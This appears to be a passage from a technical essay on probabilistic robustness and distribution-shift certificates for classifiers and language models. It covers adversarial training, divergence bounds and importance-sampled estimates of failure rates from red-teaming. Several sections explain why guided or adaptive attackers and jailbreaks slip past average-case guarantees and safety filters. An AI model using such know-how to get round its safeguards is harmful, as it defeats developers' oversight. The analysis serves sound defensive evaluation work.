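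Adversarial training performs clearly better than CVaR when the noise is stronger than expected. With random changes four times as large as the smallest ones in the test, the adversarially trained network classified 94.85% of the perturbed copies correctly, compared with 68.27% for CVaR. It also trained faster, taking 30 seconds per pass through the training data compared with 61 for CVaR, although Robey and colleagues had reported that CVaR needed considerably less computation. On these grounds, *PRBench* suggests that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at probabilistic robustness, because strong adversarial training already provides much of it.

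The CVaR network's accuracy was 41.79% against ten steps of PGD, 33.45% against twenty, and zero against the strongest attacks. The adversarially trained network's accuracy against the strongest attacks was 46.34%.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) describes a method that improved accuracy on random perturbations but reduced it under attack, compared with standard adversarial training. The method trains on adversarial examples but gives less weight to the most extreme ones. On CIFAR-10, with one common network design, accuracy under the strongest random noise rose from 77.03% to 80.62%, while accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.80% to 32.53%.

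They justify the method with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, stated in terms of the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Most of the terms cancel, leaving a simple argument about averages. A network that picks a wrong label gives the right one a probability of at most one half, so its loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) is at least 0.69. If the mean loss over all perturbations is 0.07, at most about 10% of them can cause errors. The bound does not show where the errors are or how hard they are to find.

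### Repairing the definition

Robey and colleagues' condition does not separately check the unperturbed image, so a classifier can get that image wrong and incur no loss, as Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) point out in *It Begins with a Boundary*. They draw a decision boundary with a thin spike that reaches just far enough to put a data point on the wrong side. The spike takes up very little of the space around the point, so the classifier labels nearly all of the perturbed copies correctly and the condition holds. An attacker could defeat such a classifier by sending the original image.

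Their correction charges a classifier if it errs on the image or on more than a fraction $\rho$ of the perturbations:

$$\max\left\{\mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq y],\; \mathbf{1}\big[\Pr_{\delta \sim r}[h(x+\delta) \neq y] > \rho\big]\right\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the CVaR version, the second term becomes $\min(t/\rho, 1)$, where $t$ is the failing fraction, so that a network with half the permitted failures pays half the penalty. As $\rho$ grows beyond 1, the corrected objective turns into ordinary training, whereas the original one shrinks to zero for every classifier and no longer asks for anything. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the lowest achievable loss approaches that of worst-case training in both versions. The classifier that achieves it may still be a different one, unless $r$ gives some weight to every place near $x$ where real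 data can fall. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correction did not reduce accuracy.

Robey and colleagues also hoped that the relaxed requirement would need fewer training examples. They constructed a family of classifiers for which it needs no more examples than ordinary learning, while the worst-case requirement can need arbitrarily many. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) shows that this advantage is not general. For some families that are learnable in the ordinary sense, no procedure that must return a member of the family can reliably find a nearly optimal one at tolerance $\rho$, however many examples it gets. Such a procedure can succeed if its result is instead compared with the best member at a slightly stricter tolerance, say 0.9% instead of 1%. The proof replaces the sudden jump in loss at $\rho$ with a slope between the two tolerances,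 which suggests that the jump causes the difficulty.

Mu and Lim (2025) object in *Get Global Guarantees* that the tolerated fraction of failing perturbations needs justification and that no finite sample can verify it with certainty. A tester can only reject larger failing fractions at some confidence level, which must also be justified. For example, if the failing fraction for an image were above 0.001, then 2,995 random perturbations would all pass less than 5% of the time. A tester who sees all 2,995 pass can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failing fraction for that image is at most 0.001.

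Mu and Lim propose tower robustness, a measure that combines a hypothesis test with the tower law of probability, which states that an overall average equals the average of the per-input averages. Zhao describes an earlier global measure, total statistical robustness, which is the chance, averaged over all inputs, that a random perturbation leaves the output unchanged. Such a global measure is close to an average-case failure rate over randomly perturbed inputs, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the inputs.

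### How long an attacker has to search

Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of the perturbations of an image make a classifier fail, and an attacker tries perturbations blindly, drawing each from $r$. The average number of tries until the first success is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,\rho\,(1-\rho)^{k-1} = \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

For $\rho = 0.001$, such an attacker needs a thousand tries on average, and half of such attackers succeed within 693. At the tolerance of 0.01 in the table above, the average is a hundred. A program can send a thousand queries in minutes, and few services would detect them.

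But if a strict query limit blocks the attacker after $b$ tries, the chance of success is at most $b\rho$, so ten tries at $\rho = 0.001$ succeed at most 1% of the time. This guarantee against blind search requires the limit to apply to the attacker and not just to the account, because someone with a hundred accounts has a thousand tries. An attacker who doesn't care which image fails can also spread the tries over many images and look for one that the classifier handles badly.

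Guided search finds failures far faster than random sampling. *PRBench* trained a network with uniform random noise, and for 94.9% of the CIFAR-10 images it classified correctly, the network met the tolerance $\rho = 0.01$, meaning that at most 1% of perturbations caused an error. An attacker trying perturbations at random would need at least a hundred tries on average for each of those images. Ten steps of PGD reduced the network's accuracy from 94.17% to 0.28%. Each step uses the network's gradients, which show how every pixel affects the loss and which an outsider normally can't see. But an outsider who can see the scores for each label can search in a similar way to multilevel splitting, which estimates tiny failing fractions efficiently by keeping the perturbations that bring the network closest to an error and varying those. An attacker who has a similar model can search on that model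 and send only the finished image, in which case a query limit hardly matters.

The gap between blind and guided search is so large because images have many dimensions. A random perturbation spreads itself over all of them and moves only a little way in any particular direction. Robey and colleagues calculated the consequence for perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions. If the classifier's decision boundary is flat, a fraction $\rho$ of the perturbations cross it when it lies at a distance of about

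$$v_\rho = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{d}}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)$$

from the image, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. With $\rho = 0.001$, the boundary can therefore be as close as 5.6% of $\epsilon$. An attacker who knows the right direction needs little more than a twentieth of the permitted change and succeeds every time. Tightening the tolerance barely helps, since even one failure in a billion allows the boundary to be within 11% of $\epsilon$.

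Robey and colleagues call this a blessing of high dimensions, because the classifier can meet the requirement with almost no loss of accuracy. But accuracy falls so little because the requirement leaves the decision boundary almost where it was, which is bad for security.

Choosing $r$ is a further problem with language models. Nearly all the studies in Zhao's survey concern image classifiers. One exception tests text-to-image models by randomly changing characters in the prompt, and a developer could likewise measure how often a chatbot refuses randomly misspelt versions of a harmful request. The result would be useful for users who type badly. But such a test, like the certificates for token substitutions, would miss jailbreaks that wrap the request in a long story, because a distribution of misspellings assigns those jailbreaks zero probability.

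### The cost of preparing for the worst

Defenders of the relaxed requirement reply that a worst-case requirement also does harm. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 94.38% to 84.38%, which is one extra mistake in every ten ordinary images. Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training overcompensates for rare events because it treats all perturbations alike. Zhao adds that safety engineers normally set an acceptable failure rate rather than demand zero failures. He considers worst-case robustness a matter of security, and probabilistic robustness a matter of safety and reliability.

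This argument works well for a camera that checks parts in a locked factory. The perturbations come from dust and sensor noise, which aren't aimed at the network's weak points, and ten points of accuracy would be a lot to lose for protection against an attacker who can't reach the camera. The argument is poor for a public content filter, where an error that is rare under random noise becomes common once somebody has a reason to look for it. The loss of accuracy also varies a great deal. DALE, another adversarial training method in Robey and colleagues' comparison, lost only 0.59 points of clean accuracy on SVHN and classified 51.98% of images correctly under attack.

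Even in the factory, the guaranteed failure rate holds only if the real noise resembles $r$. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of the risk for when the distribution of perturbations is unknown. A developer who knows the distribution roughly can ask for a bound that also covers nearby distributions.

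## Bounding the failure rate when the input distribution can shift by a limited amount

Suppose a developer has measured a failure rate $p$ on inputs from $D$ and expects the inputs in real use to come from some other distribution $Q$ that isn't very different. The developer can choose a way of measuring the distance between distributions, fix a radius, and ask for a bound that holds for every $Q$ within that radius of $D$. The distributions that the bound has to cover form the ambiguity set. If $F$ is the set of inputs on which the model fails, then $p = D(F)$, and the quantity to bound is

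$$q = \sup_{Q \text{ in the ambiguity set}} Q(F),$$

the highest failure rate that any of these distributions produces. At radius zero, $q$ equals $p$. With no limit on the radius, $q$ is 1 as soon as a single failing input exists, which is the worst case again. Training a model to keep such a maximum low is called distributionally robust optimisation, and the idea goes back to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on inventory management.

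### Four bounds

The simplest limit on a shift is a cap on the density ratio. Suppose that no input is more than $R$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $D$. Adding up the failing inputs gives

$$Q(F) = \sum_{x \in F} Q(x) \le R \sum_{x \in F} D(x) = Rp,$$

so $q \le \min(1, pR)$. (The largest average loss under such a cap is the conditional value at risk for the fraction $1/R$.) Someone who draws $n$ prompts from $D$ and sends only the most promising one stays within $R = n$, because that prompt had to be among the $n$ draws. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, uses the same argument for a program that picks one of $n$ replies from a language model. If $p$ is one in a million, the best of a thousand draws fails at most one time in a thousand.

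The chi-square distance measures how far the ratio $w(x) = Q(x)/D(x)$ strays from 1 on average: $\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_D[(w-1)^2]$. Since $w$ has mean 1 under $D$, subtracting the constant $p$ from the failure indicator $\mathbf{1}_F$ changes nothing in

$$Q(F) - p = \mathbb{E}_D[(w-1)(\mathbf{1}_F - p)] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[(w-1)^2]\;\mathbb{E}_D[(\mathbf{1}_F-p)^2]}.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The last factor is the variance of a variable that is 1 with probability $p$ (failure) and 0 otherwise, which is $p(1-p)$. Hence $q \le p + \sqrt{\varepsilon p(1-p)}$, capped at 1.

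The KL divergence of $Q$ from $D$ is the mean of $\ln w(x)$ when $x$ comes from $Q$. Imagine an observer who learns only whether each input fails, and not what it was. Throwing away detail can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the two resulting coins is at most the divergence $\varepsilon$ between the full distributions:

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le \varepsilon.$$

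The bound is the largest $q$ that satisfies this. It can't be lowered, because some allowed $Q$ has exactly this failure rate. We get that $Q$ by multiplying the probability of every failing input by one factor and the probability of every other input by another.

The Wasserstein distance is different in kind, because it depends on how far apart the inputs themselves are. It is the least average distance over which one has to move probability to turn $D$ into $Q$. Take the cheapest way of doing this, with average distance $\varepsilon$, and follow one input from $x$ to $x'$. If $x'$ is a failing input, then either $x$ was already within some distance $r$ of $F$, or it moved more than $r$. No more than a fraction $\varepsilon/r$ of the probability can move more than $r$, or the average would exceed $\varepsilon$. So for every $r > 0$,

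$$q \le D(\text{inputs within } r \text{ of } F) + \frac{\varepsilon}{r}.$$

Suppose that 2% of images lie within 0.5 of a failing image, 5% lie within 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. Then $r = 0.5$ gives a bound of 12% and $r = 1$ gives 10%, and the developer can use the lower one. $p$ doesn't appear in this bound, so even a model that very rarely fails gets a poor bound if most ordinary inputs are close to a failing one.

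The choice of distance matters a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose two groups of users each send half of the prompts, and one group's share then grows to 60%, while the kinds of prompts each group writes stay the same. The density ratio is 1.2 for the growing group and 0.8 for the other. If $p$ is one in a million, the density-ratio bound is 1.2 in a million. The chi-square distance is 0.04, which gives a bound of 201 in a million. The KL divergence is 0.020 nats, which gives about 2,900 in a million. All three bounds are correct, but the last two are far too high for this shift. Chi-square and KL are averages over all inputs, so an ambiguity set defined by either one also contains distributions that concentrate the whole shift on the failing inputs and leave the rest nearly unchanged.

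### What a very small failure rate is worth

| Failure rate $p$ | Bound at chi-square distance 1 | Bound at a KL radius of 1 nat | KL distance to certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.3% | 22% | 6.9 nats |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 9.5% | 13.8 nats |
| One in a billion | 0.003% | 5.9% | 20.7 nats |

With a KL radius of 1 nat, making failures a million times rarer under the original distribution reduces the bound only from 22% to 5.9%. A shifted distribution that puts a small share $q$ of its probability on failing inputs has a KL divergence of roughly $q\ln(q/p)$ from the original, where $p$ is the original failure probability, so $p$ affects the bound only through a logarithm.

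The last column is the distance at which the bound reaches 1. Setting $q = 1$ in the KL formula gives $\ln(1/p)$. An attacker who sends only inputs in $F$, in the same proportions as under $D$, is at this distance from $D$. This makes each failing input $1/p$ times as likely as before. Any other attacker who sends only failing inputs is at least as far away. For $p$ of one in a billion, the distance is 20.7 nats, or about 30 bits. Each further thousandfold reduction in $p$ adds only 6.9 nats.

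Thirty bits is enough to single out one item from a billion. Two tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about a billion combinations, and an attacker can usually write thousands of tokens, so the attacker has more than enough freedom to reach $F$. The divergence doesn't measure whether the attacker knows which tokens to write. The model that fails on a rare hash and the one that fails on an obscure format are both 20.7 nats from certain failure, though the first may be much harder to break.

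If someone sends a prompt that has probability zero under $D$, the density ratio, chi-square distance and KL divergence of their input distribution relative to $D$ are all infinite. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) give this as their reason for preferring the Wasserstein distance in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, since it stays finite even when two distributions have no inputs in common.

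### Attacks as movements of probability

Wasserstein distances also connect these bounds to the adversarial examples of the earlier sections. The distance used so far limits how far probability mass moves on average. Under the infinity-Wasserstein distance, $Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $D$ if one can turn $D$ into $Q$ without moving any of the mass further than $\varepsilon$.

*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) compares two attackers. One receives each image drawn from $D$ and may alter it by at most $\varepsilon$. The other replaces $D$ with any distribution in the infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it. Neither can change the correct labels. Pydi and Jog prove that both attackers can cause exactly the same expected loss. Altering the images one by one produces a distribution in the ball, because no probability moves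 further than $\varepsilon$. Conversely, any distribution in the ball comes with a plan for moving the probability, which the first attacker can follow image by image. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) establishes when this equivalence is rigorous, since the set of points within $\varepsilon$ of $F$ can be too irregular to have a well-defined probability.

Averaging robustness certificates for individual images over a test set gives a bound on the error rate under distribution shift. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of their ImageNet images at distance 0.5. Up to sampling error, their classifier's error rate is therefore at most 51% on every distribution in the infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5 around the test distribution.

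An attacker whose changes are limited only on average is stronger than one held to the same limit on every image. With an average limit of 0.1, the attacker can leave nine images in ten unchanged and move the tenth by a distance of 1, which a per-image limit of 0.1 would not allow. Pydi and Jog prove that any bound on the failure rate under the average limit also holds under the per-image limit.

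### Certificates for classifiers

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, computed Wasserstein certificates for neural networks by putting a price on movement. Let $\ell(z)$ be the network's loss on an input $z$, let $c(z, z_0)$ be the cost of moving $z_0$ to $z$ (they used the squared distance), and let $\gamma$ be a price per unit of cost. Define

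$$\phi_\gamma(z_0) = \sup_z \{\ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\},$$

the most an attacker can gain from $z_0$ after paying for the move. Wherever the attacker moves $z_0$, the loss there is at most $\phi_\gamma(z_0)$ plus the payment. If the average cost is at most $\rho$, the average loss is therefore at most

$$\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_D[\phi_\gamma(z_0)].$$

This bound holds for every $\gamma$, and its lowest value over all $\gamma$ equals the true worst case. It is at least as tight as the Wasserstein bound derived above when the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the movement of inputs is measured by plain distance, and $\gamma = 1/r$.

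Computing $\phi_\gamma$ is difficult because it requires finding the attacker's best move. Sinha and colleagues can do this reliably only if the network is smooth and the penalty $\gamma$ is large, which in practice means a small radius. They replaced ReLUs with a smooth alternative, and at their chosen penalty the search was well behaved for 98% of the MNIST training images. All the training methods they compared reached at least 99% accuracy on unattacked digits. Their certificate gave a valid upper limit on the worst loss on the MNIST test images, and on synthetic data it was almost tight near the radius that training had achieved. But these comparisons omitted the finite-sample error term, and they say that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical use. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives a more recent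 certificate in the same tradition, which typically requires training against a larger attack budget than the one to be guaranteed at test time.

Kumar and colleagues avoid the search by adding random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing, but with one noisy copy per image instead of 100,000. If two images are a distance $d$ apart and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, their noisy versions are hard to tell apart, and the network's chance of being right can differ between them by at most $2\Phi(d/2\sigma) - 1$. This bound grows more slowly as $d$ increases, so for a given average distance, its average over all images is largest when every image moves equally far. A shift with average distance $\varepsilon$ therefore lowers accuracy by at most $2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma) - 1$. For pixel noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, an average change of 0.25 can lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage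 points. This holds for any attacker who keeps to the average, including one who concentrates the changes on the images whose classification is easiest to change.

The method is more impressive for natural changes, where Kumar and colleagues measure distance in colour or brightness settings rather than pixels. In their colour experiments on CIFAR-10, a distance of 1 corresponds to doubling the intensity of one colour channel relative to the others. At the noise level of 10 used in one of these experiments, such a shift can reduce accuracy by at most 4 points. When they instead kept one randomly chosen colour channel of each image, the certified accuracy was 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. Computing a certificate for 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds.

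Both methods need either a smooth network or added noise. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, need only the mean and variance of a bounded loss on ordinary data. They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance $H$, which compares the square roots of the two distributions' probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. It belongs to the same family as chi-square and KL, the f-divergences. For an error rate $p$, their bound is

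$$q \le p + 2(1-H^2)\sqrt{H^2(2-H^2)\,p(1-p)} + H^2(2-H^2)(1-2p),$$

as long as $H^2 \le 1 - \sqrt{p}$. They computed versions of it that hold with 99% confidence for networks as large as EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, and for the text classifiers BERT on Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. These were the first certificates under shift for ImageNet that ruled anything out.

These bounds are looser relative to the original error rate when that rate is low. If one user group grows from 50% to 60% of the inputs, the distribution shifts by a Hellinger distance of 0.071. For a classifier with a 5% error rate, the bound for a shift of this size is 10.3%, although this particular shift could raise the error rate to at most 6%. Weber and colleagues point out that such a gap is unavoidable because the certificate covers every shift of the same size. For a failure rate of one in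 a million, the bound is about 1%, ten thousand times the original rate.

Another test used a classifier trained on digits whose colour gave away the answer, and mixed digits with swapped colours into its inputs. If 10% of the digits have swapped colours and the classifier gets all of them wrong, its error rises from 0 to 10%. The Hellinger distance between the original and mixed inputs is 0.227, and the formula then gives a bound of exactly 10%. So the bound can be tight, but only when the new inputs are as bad as possible for the classifier.

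### Certificates for language models

Bounds with an explicit radius exist for language models, but several concern the model's replies rather than its prompts. Vijayavallabh examined defences meant to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted books. Such a defence limits the KL divergence between the replies it serves and those of a safe model that never saw the books. It doesn't protect any passage whose probability $p$ under the safe model is so high that $\ln(1/p)$ is within the limit, which is the threshold derived above.

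One published defence has a budget of 3 nats per token, or 600 nats for a reply of 200 tokens. For a typical protected passage of 50 tokens, $\ln(1/p)$ is only 159.8 nats, where $p$ is the safe model's probability of producing the passage, so the certificate would allow the defence to reproduce it every time. At 0.5 nats per token, the total budget is 100 nats and the probability of reproducing the passage is bounded by 63%. Vijayavallabh's alternative is to draw 64 replies from the safe model and serve one of them. By the density-ratio bound, this multiplies the probability of any passage by at most 64, so the probability of this one is at most about $10^{-67.6}$. Even a user who adapts each question to the earlier answers can't increase the factor for a single reply, because the developer's program chooses which reply to serve.

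*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) likewise limits how far a model can diverge from a reference model, to keep it on its assigned subject. An operator who handles ten requests a second and can accept one forbidden reply a year needs a failure rate of a few per billion requests.

Recent certificates for prompts mostly cover a single distribution, with a radius of zero. *BEAVER* (2025) certifies risk from 300 prompts per task, each of which combines a request with an adversarial instruction from a fixed bank. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives certificates for models that label other models' replies, including replies to jailbreak attempts. The distribution can be full of jailbreaks, but if the mix of prompts changes, the developer has to compute the certificate again from a newly labelled sample. A new mix of attacks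 or users can also invalidate the guarantee for safety filters in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which doesn't cover adaptive attackers.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) comes closer to a bound under shift. It extends a certificate from a simple reference distribution of perturbations to the unknown real one, using the density ratio between them plus a remainder for perturbations outside a chosen range. Suppose the ratio is at most 50 and the remainder is 0.2%. To guarantee a real failure rate of at most 1%, the developer has to justify the limit of 50 and show a failure rate of at most 0.016% on the reference distribution.

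Other researchers have applied ambiguity sets to language models. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) searches for instructions that do well on the worst distribution in an f-divergence ball around the evaluation data, and *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) builds a KL ball into the training loss. Both methods may produce more robust models, but neither certifies a bound on the failure rate.

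### Who sets the radius

In all these certificates for inputs, the radius is an assumption. In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), the bound is the ordinary loss plus the radius times the model's sensitivity. The sensitivity comes from analysing the model, but the paper explicitly treats the radius as part of its assumptions about the shift. Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is largely an open problem. A developer can compare last month's inputs with this month's, but that only measures a past shift, and an attacker who later sees the certificate could cause a larger one.

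The theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most $q$ only if $Q$ is within a radius $\varepsilon$ of $D$. Nothing in the system enforces this condition, and an adaptive attacker has no reason to stay within the radius. Publishing the radius may even help the attacker by showing which shifts the guarantee doesn't cover.

A bound can also hold for the traffic as a whole and still give no protection against an individual. In the earlier example, a user found a failing prompt and sent it a thousand times on a day with a billion prompts. The user's own prompts were 20.7 nats away from $D$, but the day's traffic was only about 0.000006 nats away, since nearly all of it was ordinary. A KL certificate with that radius would have been valid for the day, and the failure rate of one in a million would have been within its bound, yet all thousand of the user's attempts succeeded. If attackers send a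 share $\lambda$ of the prompts and the rest still come from $D$, the overall failure rate is at most $(1-\lambda)p + \lambda$. That may reassure someone if each failure does little harm, but not someone who is worried about a single set of weapon instructions.

For text, the radius is hard to interpret. A Wasserstein bound needs a distance between prompts. The certificates for token substitutions use the number of edits, but this is a poor guide to meaning. Paraphrase is also a problem in practice, and *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists rewordings that flip a system's answer among the most frequent threats in deployed systems. One could instead measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which models represent texts, but a small distance would then mean only that the embedding model treats the two texts alike. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that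 fixed distance functions may not suit subtler shifts, such as those in user preferences.

Computing an f-divergence doesn't require a distance between prompts, but it does require the probability of each prompt. Most long prompts occur only once, so two samples from the same users will have hardly any prompts in common and will look infinitely far apart. Sorting prompts into categories such as language and topic and comparing their shares gives only a lower bound on the true divergence, because discarding detail can never increase a divergence. The certificate requires an upper bound. For example, traffic could keep the same mix of topics and still consist entirely of jailbreaks.

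### When users change slowly

The objection about categories matters much less if nobody is trying to make the model fail. When a service expands to a new country or students return in September, the shares of different kinds of prompt change, but nobody is searching for the bad prompts within each kind. If the prompts within each category stay roughly the same, the density ratio is about the largest factor by which any category's share grows, which the operator can read from the logs. The operator can do better by measuring the failure rate $p_k$ in each category $k$ and computing $\sum_k Q_k p_k$ for the new shares $Q_k$. An ambiguity set then adds a margin for whatever the categories miss, which is the main reason to use these bounds for accidental failures.

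Some margin for shift is necessary. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) studied a method that lets a language model abstain when it is unsure, with a threshold set on one dataset to keep the error rate below a target. When the same threshold was applied to another dataset, it missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. These abrupt changes of dataset probably overstate the problem for an established service, whose user base drifts gradually. The paper recommends checking again after any shift.

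Checking continuously can work better than a fixed margin. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested ways of deciding when a model should answer medical and mathematical questions, and reordered the questions so that, for example, the easy ones came first. Several methods with fixed guarantees exceeded their risk limit in all ten runs of some tests, while an online method, which keeps adjusting during use, never exceeded its limit. An online method needs to find out fairly soon whether answers were right, which is much easier for exam questions than for rare harmful replies.

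New kinds of prompt are harder to handle than changes in the mix of known kinds, because the test set may contain none of them. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) studied the chance that a reply to a toxic user prompt begins with an offensive word. They applied Jones and colleagues' forecasting method to small sets of these prompts to predict the highest chance in larger sets. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, even though the small and larger sets came from the same collection.

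For common errors, a developer can use the bounds to calculate how much drift is tolerable. If a classifier makes 5% errors and may make up to 10%, it can tolerate a KL divergence of 0.021 nats, just enough to cover a user group growing from 50% to 60% of traffic. If the failure rate is one in a million and may rise to at most ten in a million, the tolerable divergence is only 0.000014 nats, and no comparison of text logs could show that the traffic had stayed that close. The density-ratio bound allows a factor of ten in the same situation, so a developer worried about rare failures needs a reason to believe that no kind of failing prompt will become more than ten times as common.

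## What a search for attacks can and cannot show about a probability

A developer can search for the kinds of prompt that make a model fail. A successful search proves that the model can fail, but estimating the probability of failure from the results requires information that red teams seldom have.

### Finding a failure and estimating how often failures occur

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, compared the two tasks in two computer simulations. In the first, an agent drives a car round a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In the second, an agent controls a humanoid body from a random standing posture and fails if the head drops below 70 centimetres. A typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, or runs, after slightly fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. A tester who ran another 300,000 episodes would have had a 6.5% chance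 of seeing no fall.

To speed this up, Uesato and colleagues trained a second neural network, a failure predictor, to estimate the probability $f(x)$ that the agent fails from the starting condition $x$. The finished agent fails too rarely to supply enough examples, so the predictor learned from episodes saved during training, when the agent failed more often. This only works if the failures during training resemble those of the finished agent. The predictor can be wrong about how often the finished agent fails, as long as it correctly ranks starting conditions by risk.

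To find a failure, their program draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 postures at random, runs the agent only on the one with the highest $f(x)$, and repeats this until the agent fails. The table shows how many episodes each task took. The search figures are medians over five agents, and the estimation figures are the number of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time.

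| Task | Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| | With predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate | Random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| | With predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the time to the first failure dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The predictor made the search 198 times more efficient for driving and 3,100 times more efficient for the humanoid, but estimation only 14 and 34 times more efficient. A search can stop at the first failure, whereas an estimate must count every kind of failure in the right proportion. If $f$ were exactly right, the fastest search would run the most dangerous start repeatedly, and the tester would learn nothing about any other.

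Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search that reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It was often much faster than random testing, but it can miss failures no matter how long it runs, because an agent may learn to handle those starting conditions and still fail from others. In the driving task, the agent did not crash from any of the old starting conditions that could still occur. Testing a chatbot on a list of old jailbreaks has the same weakness.

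### Weighting each failure

A search draws its test inputs from a proposal distribution $Q$, which favours dangerous inputs. To learn about the ordinary distribution $D$, the tester has to correct for this. If $C_t$ is 1 when the model fails on the test input $x_t$ and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ tests is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{D(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\, C_t.$$

The fraction is called the importance weight. If the search makes an input a thousand times as likely as it is in ordinary use, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as $Q$ gives a nonzero probability to every input that occurs under $D$ and can cause a failure.

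Suppose one ordinary prompt in 100,000 is in a certain rare language, and a tester runs 1,000 test prompts, half of them in that language. The model fails on 100 of those 500 and on no others, so the raw failure rate is 10%. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, the tester weights each failure by the language's share of ordinary prompts divided by its share of test prompts, which is $0.00001/0.5$, or 0.00002. The estimate is then $100 \times 0.00002/1{,}000$, or two in a million. For this estimate to be accurate, the tester must know how common the language is in ordinary traffic, and the test prompts must resemble what its speakers write.

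Uesato and colleagues could calculate their weights without knowing $D(x)$ because they drew starts from $D$ and kept each one with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. $D(x)$ then cancels out, and the weight is the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over all starts drawn from $D$, divided by $\sqrt{f(x)}$. If $f$ is exact, no other proposal distribution gives an estimate with lower variance.

A red teamer, by contrast, writes new prompts rather than picking them from ordinary traffic. Nobody knows how likely this person was to write a particular prompt after seeing 39 refusals, or how likely an ordinary user is to write it, beyond that the second probability is tiny. Without both probabilities, the attempts can't be weighted, so the share that succeed is not a failure probability for ordinary use. That share also depends on how the team spends its time. A team that stops after its first success reports a lower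 share than one that goes on to send fifty variations of the same prompt.

### A precise estimate that is a hundred times too low

Even with correct weights, an estimate can be badly wrong if the search misses something. Suppose a model fails only on two groups of prompts. Group A makes up one in a million ordinary prompts and group B one in ten thousand, so the true failure rate is 101 in a million. The tester knows about group A but has never thought of group B.

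The tester runs 1,000 tests, drawing about half of them from group A and the rest from ordinary traffic. The model fails on all of the roughly 500 prompts from group A. Each of those was about 500,000 times as likely in the test as in ordinary use, so its weight is 0.000002, and the estimate is

$$\frac{500 \times 0.000002}{1{,}000} = 0.000001.$$

The standard error is about 3% of the estimate, so the tester would report a failure rate of one in a million with a narrow margin of error, even though the true rate is about a hundred times higher.

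About 95% of such test runs include no prompt from group B. Nearly all the others include one, which has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to 0.2%, twenty times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but no single run is likely to come close to the true value. If the tester had drawn every prompt from group A, more tests would have narrowed the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

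Plain sampling would have done better here, since 30,000 ordinary prompts include at least one from group B 95% of the time. Uesato and colleagues accept that their method will often underestimate the risk if the predictor underrates some starts. They suggest running plain sampling alongside it, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using the plain estimate if plain sampling finds several failures. They also argue that their estimates could not have been so accurate if the predictor had missed a major kind of failure. But they knew how accurate the estimates were only because they had also run 5 million plain driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, and a tester who needs importance sampling usually can't run that many.

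### A thousand attempts without a success

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 independent attempts on a model and none succeeds. As with random perturbations that all pass, this gives an upper limit on the success rate. The team can say with 95% confidence that an attempt of this kind succeeds at most about 0.3% of the time, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance of 1,000 failures in a row.

If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts fails every time with probability $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. The test therefore doesn't rule out near-certain success for an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts as the team did. To show that 10,000 attempts have at most a 1% chance of success, the team would have to make about three million attempts without a success.

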